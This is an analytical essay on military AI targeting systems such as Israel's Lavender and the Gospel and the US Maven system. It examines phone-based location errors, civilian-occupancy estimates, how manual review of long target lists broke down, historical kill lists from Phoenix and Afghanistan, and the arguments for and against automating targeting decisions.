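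Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that tracks phones and notifies operators when a marked person enters a particular place, but it could not confirm any other technical details. The figure for how many people were tracked therefore comes only from the officers' testimony, and the tool's precision is unknown.

The program detects a phone's arrival, which shows that the man is home only if the phone is in the right building and he is carrying it. If his wife brings it back from the market, the phone has arrived without him. If he goes out and leaves it charging in the kitchen, the program still places the phone at home.

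The most common ways to locate a phone use the cell towers it can connect to or the GPS position it calculates from satellite signals. Using GPS for surveillance requires access to the phone's GPS data. Human Rights Watch concludes that neither method alone is accurate enough for a precision attack, but gives no margin of error in metres.

An error of 200 metres in a phone's location hardly affects an estimate of how many people have left a district, but it can put the phone in a different family's house. Before the war, about 2.3 million people lived on Gaza's 365 square kilometres, or roughly 6,300 per square kilometre. At that density, a circle with a radius of 50 metres would contain about 50 people on average, and one with a radius of 200 metres about 800. The figures would be higher in the cities.

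The war made it harder to locate phones by cell tower. Israel cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station there ran out of fuel, and the telephone network suffered massive damage. With fewer towers working, staff have less information for estimating a phone's position. When a phone's battery dies, they may have only its last known location, which the owner may have left hours ago. If he recharges the phone at home and switches it on, software may wrongly record the returning signal as an arrival.

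These are reasons not to rely on phones alone. An army can also watch the door with a drone or listen for the man's voice. Human Rights Watch could not document how far Israel combined its tools with other intelligence. Israeli strikes in Lebanon suggest how much the quality of information can vary. In a suburb of Beirut, a strike on a single room killed Muhammad Ali Kourani, whom Israel identified as an Iranian Quds Force operative, while his wife and children survived behind little more than a wall. The attacker could not have known which room to hit from a rough phone location. New Lines Magazine's *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* contrasts this strike with others that damaged whole buildings.

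### The hours between alert and strike

Even a correct alert can be out of date by the time of the strike. In one case described to +972 Magazine, staff understood that a target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

Another officer said a man might be home in the evening and then sleep elsewhere, perhaps underground, without the army knowing. Staff sometimes checked his location again and sometimes decided that his presence "in the last few hours" was enough. One source said he had attacked houses "many times" when the target was not there. Three sources said they had witnessed an incident in which the army bombed a private home and later learned that the target had been elsewhere.

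B. said that aircraft came at 5 a.m. and bombed all the houses his team had marked, which is one reason for the delay. Grouping strikes uses aircraft efficiently, but it means that no house is hit until the next raid, however early the alert came. If a man has a 5% chance of leaving in any given hour and does not return, the chance that he is still inside after seven hours is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A second check just before the strike would remove most of the error caused by the delay, however accurate the original alert was.

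The problem seems to have continued after the first months. Sources quoted in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb them* (2025) said that in spring 2025 the army still allowed strikes without confirming in real time that the target was in the building. One said that many recent attacks had killed only civilians.

Nobody has published a figure for how often this happened, and the army may not have one. The officers said that intelligence staff usually listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died, but that the army had dropped this check for junior suspects. They often did not know whether the target had been killed.

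### Who else is in the house

Staff also have to estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. In earlier wars, they spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house and put the number in the target's file. According to +972 Magazine, software largely replaced this work after October 2023. It began with the number of people who had lived in the house before the war, based on the building's size and a list of residents, and then adjusted for evacuation:

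estimated occupants = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood still there

If half the neighbourhood had apparently left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Some results were not even whole numbers.

The military used phones to estimate how many people had evacuated. By mid-October 2023, it was tracking more than a million phones and colour-coding each of the 620 blocks by how many people remained. An average block would have had about 3,700 residents before the war. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the New York Times that the system was not perfect but "gives you the information you need to make a decision". TRT World, citing another outlet's investigation, reports that the army compared the number of active phones with the estimated population before deciding whether to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software approved the bombing if less than 25%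 of the population seemed to be there.

A phone count cannot distinguish people who have left from people whose phones are off. If everyone in a block stays but power cuts leave 80% of their phones off, the block looks the same as one that 80% of residents have left. Engineers could correct for this if they knew how many phones had lost power, but no source reports that they did.

An estimate that is correct for a neighbourhood can be badly wrong for a single house. Suppose ten houses each have ten residents, and half the people leave. The remaining 50 gather for safety in two houses, 25 in each. The software assigns five people to each of the ten houses. Its total is correct, but eight houses are empty and a strike on either of the other two would endanger 25 people.

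The entry alert makes this worse, because staff bomb houses that a target has apparently just entered, and people are more likely to enter houses that are still in use. In the example, the target would probably go to one of the two crowded houses, so the neighbourhood average would underestimate the danger at the house the army intended to strike.

Families in Gaza moved in together. One source told +972 Magazine that the army had bombed a house "without knowing that there were several families inside, hiding together". People had also done this in earlier wars. Manar al-'Attar told the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem about a building where 29 members of one family lived. A frightened sister-in-law, whose own house had been bombed in 2009, came to stay the evening before Israeli aircraft struck the building, so a list of residents would not have included her.

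One of the officers said the army knew that the estimates could be wrong but used them because they were faster. The army told the magazine that it individually assesses the expected civilian harm before each attack. This statement and the officers' account can both be true if the file contained a separate number for each house but nobody had looked at the house to obtain it.

By May 2025, the software was marking neighbourhoods green if it estimated that no more than 20% of residents remained, so a house where ten people lived could be counted as having two people in it. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the whole area where he was working in Khan Younis was green and clearly still had people in it. That month, a strike in the city hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, killing nine of her ten children and fatally injuring her husband. The army said that it had targeted suspects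 and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The magazine does not establish what estimate, if any, staff used for that house.

### How a wrong phone produces a wrong home

If staff find a man's home by following a phone wrongly attributed to him, they will have the wrong address, an entry alert for the wrong person, and an estimate of civilian deaths for the wrong household. B. said that when a target gives his phone away, the new user "will be bombed in his house with his family".

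Taking the suspect's address from independent records offers some protection. If the records show a home in one neighbourhood and the phone thought to be his is in another overnight, an analyst has a reason to ask who is using the phone. Displacement removes much of that protection, because when almost everybody is sleeping away from home, the mismatch looks normal and the analyst may change the address to match the phone.

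The analysts in Takhar found that the man on the phone used a different name from the man they were looking for, and they decided the name was an alias.

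## Why manual review breaks down as the list grows

The manual procedure suited a list of a few dozen commanders. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the list grew within weeks to as many as 37,000 people, once the Israeli army had made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The IDF denies that such a kill list existed.

### The arithmetic

Suppose one analyst needs an eight-hour day to check one person properly; the army has not published a real figure. Five analysts could then work through 40 files in eight days. With 37,000 files, 100 analysts would need 370 working days, and the first file would be more than a year old when they closed the last. At 20 seconds per name, the time one officer said he spent, one person could finish the list in about 206 hours, or 26 working days.

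Whatever the real figure is, the work has to fit into the time available:

names × hours per name ≤ analysts × hours each analyst works

If commanders want the list ready in two weeks, 100 analysts working eight hours every day have 11,200 hours in total, or about 18 minutes for each of the 37,000 names. Spending a full eight-hour day on each name would require more than 2,600 analysts.

When the list outgrows its analysts, an army can find more analysts, shorten the list, spend less time on each name or automate some of the work. Analysts are hard to find quickly because they need Arabic, training and security clearance. Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander who wrote as Y.S., argued in his book that no number of people could produce enough targets per day during a war. He described people as a bottleneck both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them.

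If a machine only finds targets faster, the backlog moves to the person who approves them. The machine saves time at the approval step only if that person checks less than before.

### Files go out of date

The calculation so far assumes that a file stays correct once someone has checked it. A man's membership of an armed group may last for years, but his address can change in a month and his phone in a day. Staff therefore have to keep returning to files they have already finished:

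checks needed per day = names ÷ days that a check stays good

If phone and address details stay accurate for 30 days, a list of 37,000 names needs about 1,230 checks a day. At an hour per check, 154 analysts would have to work full time just to keep existing files current. A team of 100 could maintain at most 24,000 names, or 5,600 if displacement makes those details go out of date after a week.

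It can also be hard to tell whether a detail is out of date. A reporter for DW (2014) spent a morning trying to reach two Taliban spokesmen on numbers that a contact had described as current, but both phones stayed off. The men might have changed their numbers, or they might have kept their phones off except to make calls.

Software can follow thousands of phones without getting tired, but somebody still has to recheck who is carrying them.

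### How fast Israel produced targets

Most published figures on the speed of Israeli target production concern the Gospel, a separate program from Lavender. According to +972 Magazine, the Gospel marks buildings and structures that the army says militants operate from, while Lavender marks people. This division may not be strict. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told NPR that the Gospel's recommendations could include individual fighters as well as rocket launchers and command posts (Brumfiel, 2023, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*).

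As Mimran described it, other programs gather and classify the intelligence, and the Gospel then recommends a target to an analyst. An analyst who accepts the recommendation can pass the target to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive it through an app on military smartphones.

He estimated that 20 officers working by hand might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By those estimates, the software is at least 50 times faster.

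| Source of targets | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 officers working by hand | 50–100 in 300 days | Targets of all kinds |
| The Gospel and associated systems | About 200 in 10–12 days | Suggestions of all kinds, before an analyst's decision |
| Israeli strikes in the May 2021 conflict | 1,500, about 200 of them from the Gospel | Targets struck, of all kinds |
| Israeli strikes, 7 October to mid-December 2023 | More than 22,000 | Targets struck, of all kinds; share from software unknown |
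| Lavender at its peak | Up to 37,000 | People marked |

Mimran's comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because it sets targets that officers had finished against suggestions that an analyst still had to review. It also suggests that one day per file is too low an estimate. Twenty officers working for 300 days is 6,000 days of work, or 60 to 120 days for each target. At 60 days per name, 100 officers working 300 days a year would need 74 years to get through 37,000 names. Some of the original officers' time presumably went into finding the targets, and they may have had other duties, so 74 years is not a forecast. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that the army could have applied its old procedure to the new list.

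Reviewers who spend only seconds on each name will also supply very few rejections for a program to learn from. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, reviewed the Gospel's use in 2021 and found that the system had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things analysts had considered and rejected, because the military had not kept them. Blaise Misztal, the group's vice president, told Brumfiel he hoped the military had since fixed this.

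### The demand for more

The officers describe commanders who wanted more targets than staff could supply. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said superiors "really shouted at us" to bring more targets and that his team got through its targets very quickly. He also said people around him were frustrated that the army was not attacking enough.

Another officer, C., seemed to say the opposite. He said nobody cared if an attack fell through, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". Both accounts can be true, because staff could have tens of thousands of names and still have no target to send to the air force on a given night. A man on the list became a usable target only when his score was high enough, he appeared to be at home and the expected civilian deaths were under the ceiling. B. said that when the army cut the ceiling from 15 civilians to five, attacks became very difficult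 because the whole family was often at home.

Analysts had a reason to approve doubtful names, even with many others in reserve, because their superiors were counting attacks. Rejecting a name took longer than the seconds needed to approve it and didn't add to the count. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Brumfiel that this kind of acceleration leaves reviewers less and less room for judgment.

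In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia says that as the IDF used up the targets it had prepared earlier, it apparently moved towards striking ones it had only just found. Such strikes leave less time to estimate how many civilians will die.

### The Phoenix files

Armies kept long lists of suspects before they had machine learning. From 1968 to 1972, the Phoenix programme coordinated South Vietnamese police, militias and soldiers, with American advisers, against the "Viet Cong infrastructure". This was the official name for the mostly civilian network that ran the communist movement's political organisation in the South.

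*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analyses the programme's last national database, which covers July 1970 to December 1972. Staff in district and province offices copied details from paper files onto standard forms, and the national police transferred this information to punch cards and then to a mainframe. The database records up to 45 details about each of 73,712 suspects.

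The total of 73,712 records overstates the length of the wanted list, because staff opened 48,074 of them only after the suspect had died, been detained or defected. The other 25,638 began as files on people still at large, and Douglass calls them a kind of growing wish list. Phoenix had committees in 228 districts, so an even spread would have given each district about 112 of these files. It could keep this list by hand because it divided the work among hundreds of local offices and had years to do it.

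The evidence rule, as written, was fairly demanding. The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a briefing to help William Colby through his Senate confirmation hearings, says that if a suspect lived among the population with a genuine identity card, an official could sign an arrest order only after three separate reports from different agencies. The briefing defends a programme Colby had overseen, so it is better evidence of the rule than of how often officials followed it.

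The rule also applied to arrests. Douglass found that 45% of the suspects Phoenix counted as "neutralized" were captives, 24% were defectors and 31% were dead. A prisoner can at least dispute the file, and the authorities can release him.

The South Vietnamese government set quotas to push its forces to act. According to the CIA briefing, the quotas included specific goals for senior figures so that local forces could not meet the whole quota with minor ones. A history of the programme quoted in *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011) says that the allies reported many people as members who were not, and that the South Vietnamese often gave high ranks to corpses. Quotas would encourage such false reports, although the quoted passage does not name them as the cause. Officials knew early on that the totals were uncertain. A CIA (1968) memorandum reported 11,066 neutralised members in ten months,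 but added that it was impossible to determine whether the number accurately reflected the organisation's losses.

Douglass's findings on the quality of the database are mixed. Nearly half its cells are empty, though some are empty because the field does not apply, such as the prison sentence of a suspect still at large. About half of the people neutralised held voluntary or support positions. Slightly more than half had been unknown to the security forces and were listed only after they were neutralised, so the list did not guide the operations against them. Even so, he concludes that the government tracked and targeted many suspects with verifiable links to the movement.

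One mistake in the database misled researchers decades later. Staff marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three sources or one irrefutable source had identified him. In 2007, the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used this field and found that confirmed suspects were much less likely to be killed, captured or persuaded to defect than unconfirmed ones. Douglass traced the result to a file conversion that had turned blanks into the word "No", so that all 48,074 records opened after a suspect's death, capture or defection counted as unconfirmed. The database cannot show whether better evidence affected what happened to a suspect. Anyone who had used that field to choose targets would have mistaken a formatting error for information about thousands of people.

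Phoenix may still have succeeded on its own terms. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* concludes that it helped the war effort but did the United States substantial political harm. *CIA's Phoenix Program Flies Again* (2009) relays RAND's point that North Vietnamese officials later called the programme "extremely destructive" to their village and hamlet organisation. A programme can damage an enemy organisation in this way even if many names on its list are wrong, as long as enough are right.

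### The Afghanistan list

NATO's list in Afghanistan, the Joint Prioritized Effects List, was much shorter, although reports of its length vary. A leaked document cited by Common Dreams (2011) put it at 2,058 names in October 2009, and Der Spiegel (2010) reported up to 3,000. Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2015), which drew on secret documents from 2009 to 2011, gave a maximum of about 750 at any one time.

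The higher figures may count everyone who had ever been on the list. In the summer of 2010, NATO added an Afghan army deserter to the list as number 3,341, when it held 669 people. New names evidently kept replacing old ones, which fits a 2009 CIA study's finding that the Taliban were good at replacing lost leaders.

Before adding a name, staff spent months gathering evidence, including intercepted calls, informants' reports and photographs. A regional commander then made the decision. Some people were listed only for observation or arrest. But the list also included many middle- and low-ranking Taliban and, from October 2008, drug traffickers, so the definition of a target widened here too.

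The check just before a strike could be much less thorough than the one that put a man on the list. When a known phone number became active, staff compared the speaker's voice with a recording if they had one. According to Der Spiegel, the suspect only had to give his name once in a monitored conversation. For the next 24 hours, this counted as positive identification and could justify an airstrike. The time limit shows that NATO understood how quickly such information expires, but a man can hand his phone to someone else within an hour.

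There seems to be no published audit of how many names on the list were wrong. At the time of the Takhar strike in September 2010, the list held 744 people, about a fiftieth of Lavender's reported total. If Kate Clark's account is right, analysts misidentified the man despite a short list and plenty of time, so a lighter workload would probably not have saved him.

### Human limits or a choice

Defenders of automation attribute the breakdown to limited human capacity. They argue that if an armed group has tens of thousands of members and the law permits attacks on all of them, the target list will be long because the group is large. An intelligence source who defended Lavender told +972 Magazine that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target", and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. Sylvia accepts part of this argument, saying that nobody could sort Israel's raw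 surveillance data by hand and that tired analysts make mistakes too.

The opposing argument is that the army created the workload by deciding to attack junior members in their homes. Soldiers can tell that a man shooting at them is a fighter from his conduct, but they need a file to establish this when he is at home asleep with his children.

The law also requires verification before an attack, not before a name goes on a list. In December 2023, the military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day. At that rate, with one analyst per target, a team of 100 could have spent more than three hours on each target, and a team of 250 could have spent a full working day. Those strikes included buildings and equipment, so there were presumably fewer people to verify.

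The army could have tracked only the men whose files analysts had finished, even though nobody knew which of the 37,000 men would come home on a given night. With 100 analysts each taking a day per file, it would have had 1,400 verified names after two weeks. It would have carried out fewer attacks, and some real militants would have lived to fight Israeli troops. Those are serious consequences for a commander to accept, but they don't make careful checking impossible.

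The army's later conduct also counts against the argument from necessity. Sources told +972 Magazine that by spring 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure. The officer E. said the main reason was a shortage of bombs. If the army could shorten the list because it had too few bombs, it could also have done so because it had too few analysts.

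Sylvia seems right that human choices explain why review shrank to seconds. Commanders chose both the number of people to check, 37,000, and the deadline of a few weeks, which together made careful checking impossible. But he goes slightly too far in blaming failures of accuracy "solely on human choices", because, as Takhar suggests, no amount of checking would catch every mistake.

The Afghanistan list shows how much the standard for adding a name can affect a list's length. German officers would nominate a man only if he had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks, and they had to send a detailed file to a military headquarters near Berlin and then to the defence ministry. In September 2010, only 11 of the 744 names came from the northern region under German command. The strict rules were probably not the only reason for the low number, since Germany, according to the retired German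 general Egon Ramms, "ran a stabilization mission, while the Americans conducted a war".

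## The case for automating the decision

People who defend automated targeting may be defending different things. An army can automate the search for targets, so that software searches the data and proposes people or objects that look like the enemy. It can also automate approval, so that each proposed target is attacked unless somebody objects. If it automates only the search, an analyst can still examine every result from scratch.

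American officials defend automating the search for targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN).

B., a senior officer who used Lavender, defends near-automatic approval for junior suspects. He told +972 Magazine that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Staff still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a bombing.

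Yossi Sariel, the Unit 8200 commander who wrote as Y.S., is less clear about how far to automate the decision. +972 Magazine reports that his book leaves the decision to attack to people. But in his chapter on defence, he calls targeting decisions "mutual decisions" of people and machines, and he counts human approval among the bottlenecks that such a team could overcome. He is clearer about lone attackers, saying that the machine names suspects and people check them and decide how to act. Siman-Tov (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, cites the Unit 8200 commander's view that machines lack ethics and do not understand context, and concludes that machines will not replace people in intelligence decisions for the foreseeable future.

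### The bottleneck

Y.S.'s argument about human slowness has three premises:

1. An army can end a war quickly by leaving its enemy worse off every day, which takes a constant supply of fresh targets.
2. People cannot find and approve targets at that rate, however many of them the army assigns to the job.
3. People and machines working together can.

He concludes that armies should build a "targets machine" and let it share in the decisions.

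He has in mind a war with Hezbollah, which fired more than 4,000 rockets at Israel in 33 days in 2006, or about 120 a day. He expected thousands a day in the next war. He asks readers to imagine an army with 80,000 targets ready before the fighting and 1,500 new ones every day. He estimates that thousands of investigators would need several years to prepare the 80,000 by hand, and that within weeks or months the army would no longer know which were still relevant.

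The argument for automating targeting decisions is good when the target is a rocket launcher, because a launcher the army fails to find today can kill people tomorrow. It is weaker when the target is a junior militant at home, who is much harder to identify.

The argument also depends on whether hitting more targets shortens a war. The evidence from Gaza is discouraging. Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in about ten weeks in 2023, and it was still bombing the territory in May 2025. The war might have lasted longer with fewer strikes, but a shortage of targets was evidently not the main reason it continued.

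Y.S. acknowledges that machine learning needs thousands of examples, while every war is unique and the enemy tries to confuse the machine. He thinks engineers can get around this by modelling the data rather than the war. That may work for the shape of a launcher, but it is less likely to work for civilians' habits, which change when the bombing starts.

### Maven and the race with rivals

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a strike proceeds:

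1. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources of data in 2024.
2. Computer-vision programs, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A person checks the label and selects a target.
4. The software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
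5. The person orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also let analysts question the data in ordinary language.

Maven automates the search and the choice of weapon, and leaves approval to a person. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* describes an early trial in 2020 in which a program identified a decommissioned tank on a training ground in North Carolina. Soldiers confirmed the identification, and the system then sent the order to fire to a rocket launcher.

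Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, gives the best reason to think automation can save time without making the checks worse. He said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same staff could analyse about 33 times as many targets and give each one as much thought as before.

Maven's supporters quote impressive figures that don't agree very well. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has said that staff planned an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya's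 *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. The first claim is a hundredfold saving in staff and the second is tenfold, but both could be true because planning a war is a different job from finding urgent targets. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.

These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports tests in which Maven identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominate its training data. These results are older, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then.

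Software can find more objects than analysts do, even if it recognises a smaller share of what it examines, because it can examine more images. Suppose 1,000 enemy vehicles are spread evenly across a set of images, and analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the images. If they recognise 84% of the vehicles they see, they find 84. Software that examines every image and recognises 60% finds 600. Y.S. says that a 70% or 80% match is usually good enough when engineers test a targets machine on new data. Those rates are tolerable for a search if somebody checks the results before an attack, but they would be alarming as a standard for approving one.

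The Pentagon calls its 2026 strategy "AI-first". In March of that year, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent budget programme. In his memo, he called for "AI-enabled decisionmaking" to be the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and commanders across its forces.

The argument for this policy is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has the advantage in war. Rivals can also automate, and some of them care less about civilian deaths. An army that waits for people at every step will therefore lose to one that does not. Y.S. adds that the best AI is privately owned, so an enemy could get ahead by buying it.

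The strength of this argument depends on how much of the delay comes from human approval and whether the delay matters in the fight at hand. Delay plainly matters when missiles are already in the air, but it mattered much less in the Gaza case where seven hours passed between locating a man at home and bombing the house. An analyst could have spent most of that time reviewing the man's file without delaying the strike.

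Maven's supporters want a speed that would also leave people little time to approve each decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes CSET's description of the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and if 20 people divided the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Seventy-two seconds might be enough to choose between two aircraft, but not to establish a person's identity.

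General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. The command used the system in the 2026 war with Iran, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance there, according to Al-Monitor's *AI war* (2026).

### Steadiness

B. and everyone he worked with lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October. He told +972 Magazine that he trusted a "statistical mechanism" much more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly," which "made it easier."

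In his view, grief, anger and exhaustion lead people to judge similar files differently, while a program gives the same data the same score at any hour. By this reasoning, an army that wants consistent decisions should rely on the program.

A program can be consistent and still inaccurate, because it may repeat the same error. The consistency argument for automation therefore works only if the program wrongly identifies fewer people as targets than the officers it replaces. An army could test this by giving the same names to the program and to officers on a wartime shift, then investigating each name carefully. Nobody has published such a comparison for Lavender.

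Engineers can measure and correct a consistent error, which is an advantage, but the error also spreads further. A bad rule does harm in every file, while an officer bent on revenge does harm only on his own shift. Jules Hurst notes in *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), a collection from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, that a driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, while a self-driving car might carry on.

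B.'s own account of the army lowering the threshold when targets ran short also weakens his case. Emotion did not affect the program, but people under pressure still decided how suspicious a man had to look before they killed him. His argument would be considerably stronger if the army fixed the threshold in advance and commanders could not lower it during a campaign.

### Checking a sample

Before adopting Lavender's lists wholesale, the Israeli army checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the program was right about 90% of them. After that, one user said, even if you weren't sure that the machine was right about a particular man, "you know that statistically it's fine".

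This is more than an excuse for not checking. The argument for it runs:

1. Analysts do not have time to check every name properly.
2. A hurried look at each name catches few mistakes.
3. A careful check of a random sample shows roughly what share of the whole list is wrong.
4. Analysts therefore verify a list better by sampling it than by skimming it.

Factories accept batches of parts by inspecting a random sample. Suppose a target list has 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and the analysts have 100 hours. They can spend six minutes on each name or an hour on each of 100 names chosen at random. The sample will turn up about ten wrong names, so the commander can estimate that about a tenth of the list is wrong, which the six-minute checks would not allow.

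But if staff delete those ten names and attack the rest, about 90 wrong names remain. If the six-minute reviews catch even 20 of the 100 mistakes, they spare twice as many people. Sampling does better only if the commander acts on the result by rejecting the list, raising the threshold or sending the program back to its engineers. If he has already decided that 90% accuracy is good enough, sampling spares very few people.

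The case for automating the decision depends heavily on how much a quick check can catch. With Lavender it caught very little, because officers checked only that the target was male. B. was probably right that this added nothing, but he had less reason to assume that no short check could do better. An analyst with a few minutes could at least look for signs that the phone had recently changed hands.

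An obvious objection is that checking a sample only measures the accuracy of the list as a whole. Nobody has checked the people outside the sample, yet the legal test concerns doubt about each individual. Defenders answer that individual review also produces errors. If careful officers pick the wrong man one time in ten, the people they target are as likely to have been wrongly chosen as people on a list that is 90% accurate.

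That answer has some force, since no one has published an error rate for the old manual procedure. But staff find the mistakes in a sample by investigating people one at a time, so they count only mistakes that careful individual review can catch. If they find that 10% of the names in the sample are wrong, checking everyone on the list with the same care would remove roughly that 10%. Only a shortage of analysts, not human fallibility, could justify leaving those names on the list, and the army is largely responsible for that shortage.

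A sample also provides evidence only about what the analysts checked. According to the officers, the analysts checked whether the people in this sample were affiliated with Hamas. They did not check whether the army had the right phone or address for them, and their results could not establish the accuracy of lists that the army later produced with a lower threshold.

### A lower standard for junior targets

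The intelligence source who thought a junior militant was not worth the manpower made an exception for senior commanders. Trained analysts are scarce, and killing a commander does more for the war effort than killing a foot soldier. By this reasoning, the army should investigate commanders properly and accept the machine's margin of error for everyone else. He acknowledged that this meant attacking some people by mistake and killing civilians, and said you had to be willing "to live with it".

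Analysts have a sound reason to start with the commanders' files, but it doesn't justify attacking the other targets unchecked. An ordinary weighing of harm against military advantage implies that the less a target is worth, the surer the army should be before it attacks. Suppose a commander's death is worth ten units of military advantage and a foot soldier's is worth one. If the army is 90% sure it has identified each man correctly, the expected gain is 9 from the first strike and 0.9 from the second. Both strikes carry the same 10% chance of killing the wrong man and the same risk of killing his family with him.

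The source's position could still hold if mistakes about junior suspects did much less harm than mistakes about commanders. That might be true if the army attacked junior suspects in the open with small weapons, but the officers said it bombed them at home and preferred unguided bombs, which can bring down a whole building. C., another officer, explained that nobody wanted to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people.

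Hurst offers a more careful rule for when software may identify things unsupervised. He would allow it if the probable harm from a mistake is small relative to the benefit, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter passes because the user can retrieve a lost email. Bombing the wrong house does irreversible harm, and the benefit of killing a foot soldier is small. The legal presumption of civilian status also applies to low-ranking suspects.

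### Civilians whom people miss

Some researchers on civilian harm, including Larry Lewis, argue that machines may notice civilians whom people overlook. Soldiers tend to concentrate on the target they are watching. They also get tired, and there are too few of them to watch every camera. CSIS notes that in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Software can monitor every feed continuously and raise an alarm when a child walks into view, so an army that wants to spare civilians has reason to use it.

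Y.S. makes a similar promise. He imagines an army that always knows whether enemy fighters are at a rocket launcher and when it can strike without hurting civilians.

All this depends on software detecting civilians in real strike conditions, and on the warning reaching someone who will act on it. An ordinary camera may pick out a person crossing a yard but cannot see a family asleep indoors. The phone-based estimates that the army used in Gaza could also miss people whose phones were off.

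Even if the detection works, it is a reason to let software stop attacks rather than approve them. A false alarm about a civilian usually delays the army, while misidentifying someone as a target kills a person. An army persuaded by this argument could let software halt any strike on its own and still require a person to approve every strike.

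## The case for machine proposals and a human decision

The Israeli and American militaries both say that software finds and organises information, officers decide what to attack, and the existing laws of war are enough. If they are right, an army can have much of the speed of automation and still keep a person who can refuse a bad target and be held accountable for a mistaken strike.

The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that, under its directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in the directives. Commanders judge proportionality on what they know before the strike, not on its outcome.

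An analyst who reads a program's summary and agrees with it has not examined the target independently. He would have to check the intercepts and reports behind the summary, and preferably something the program never used. The IDF did not specify a minimum time or number of sources for an independent examination, so it is hard to tell what would count as a breach.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan call the software's contribution "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say its recommendations then go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them. According to Mimran, lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target and send it back. No one has published how often this happens, so it is not yet good evidence of real review.

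Hegseth gave the American version of this case in his Senate testimony: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for using any AI tool lawfully lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software.

### Law for the attack, not for the tool

Defenders of letting machines propose targets and humans decide see no need for special rules on targeting software. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whatever tool the attacker uses to choose targets. A commander who bombs a family because he trusted an unreliable informant has the same duties as one who trusted an unreliable program. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

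Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applies this reasoning to mistaken strikes. He told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on any AI system that contributed to it. He added that AI is only as good as its data, "no different than humans".

Under this approach, lawyers don't have to define artificial intelligence, and an army cannot escape the rules by calling its program a database. The approach also gives allies common ground when their policies differ. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law.

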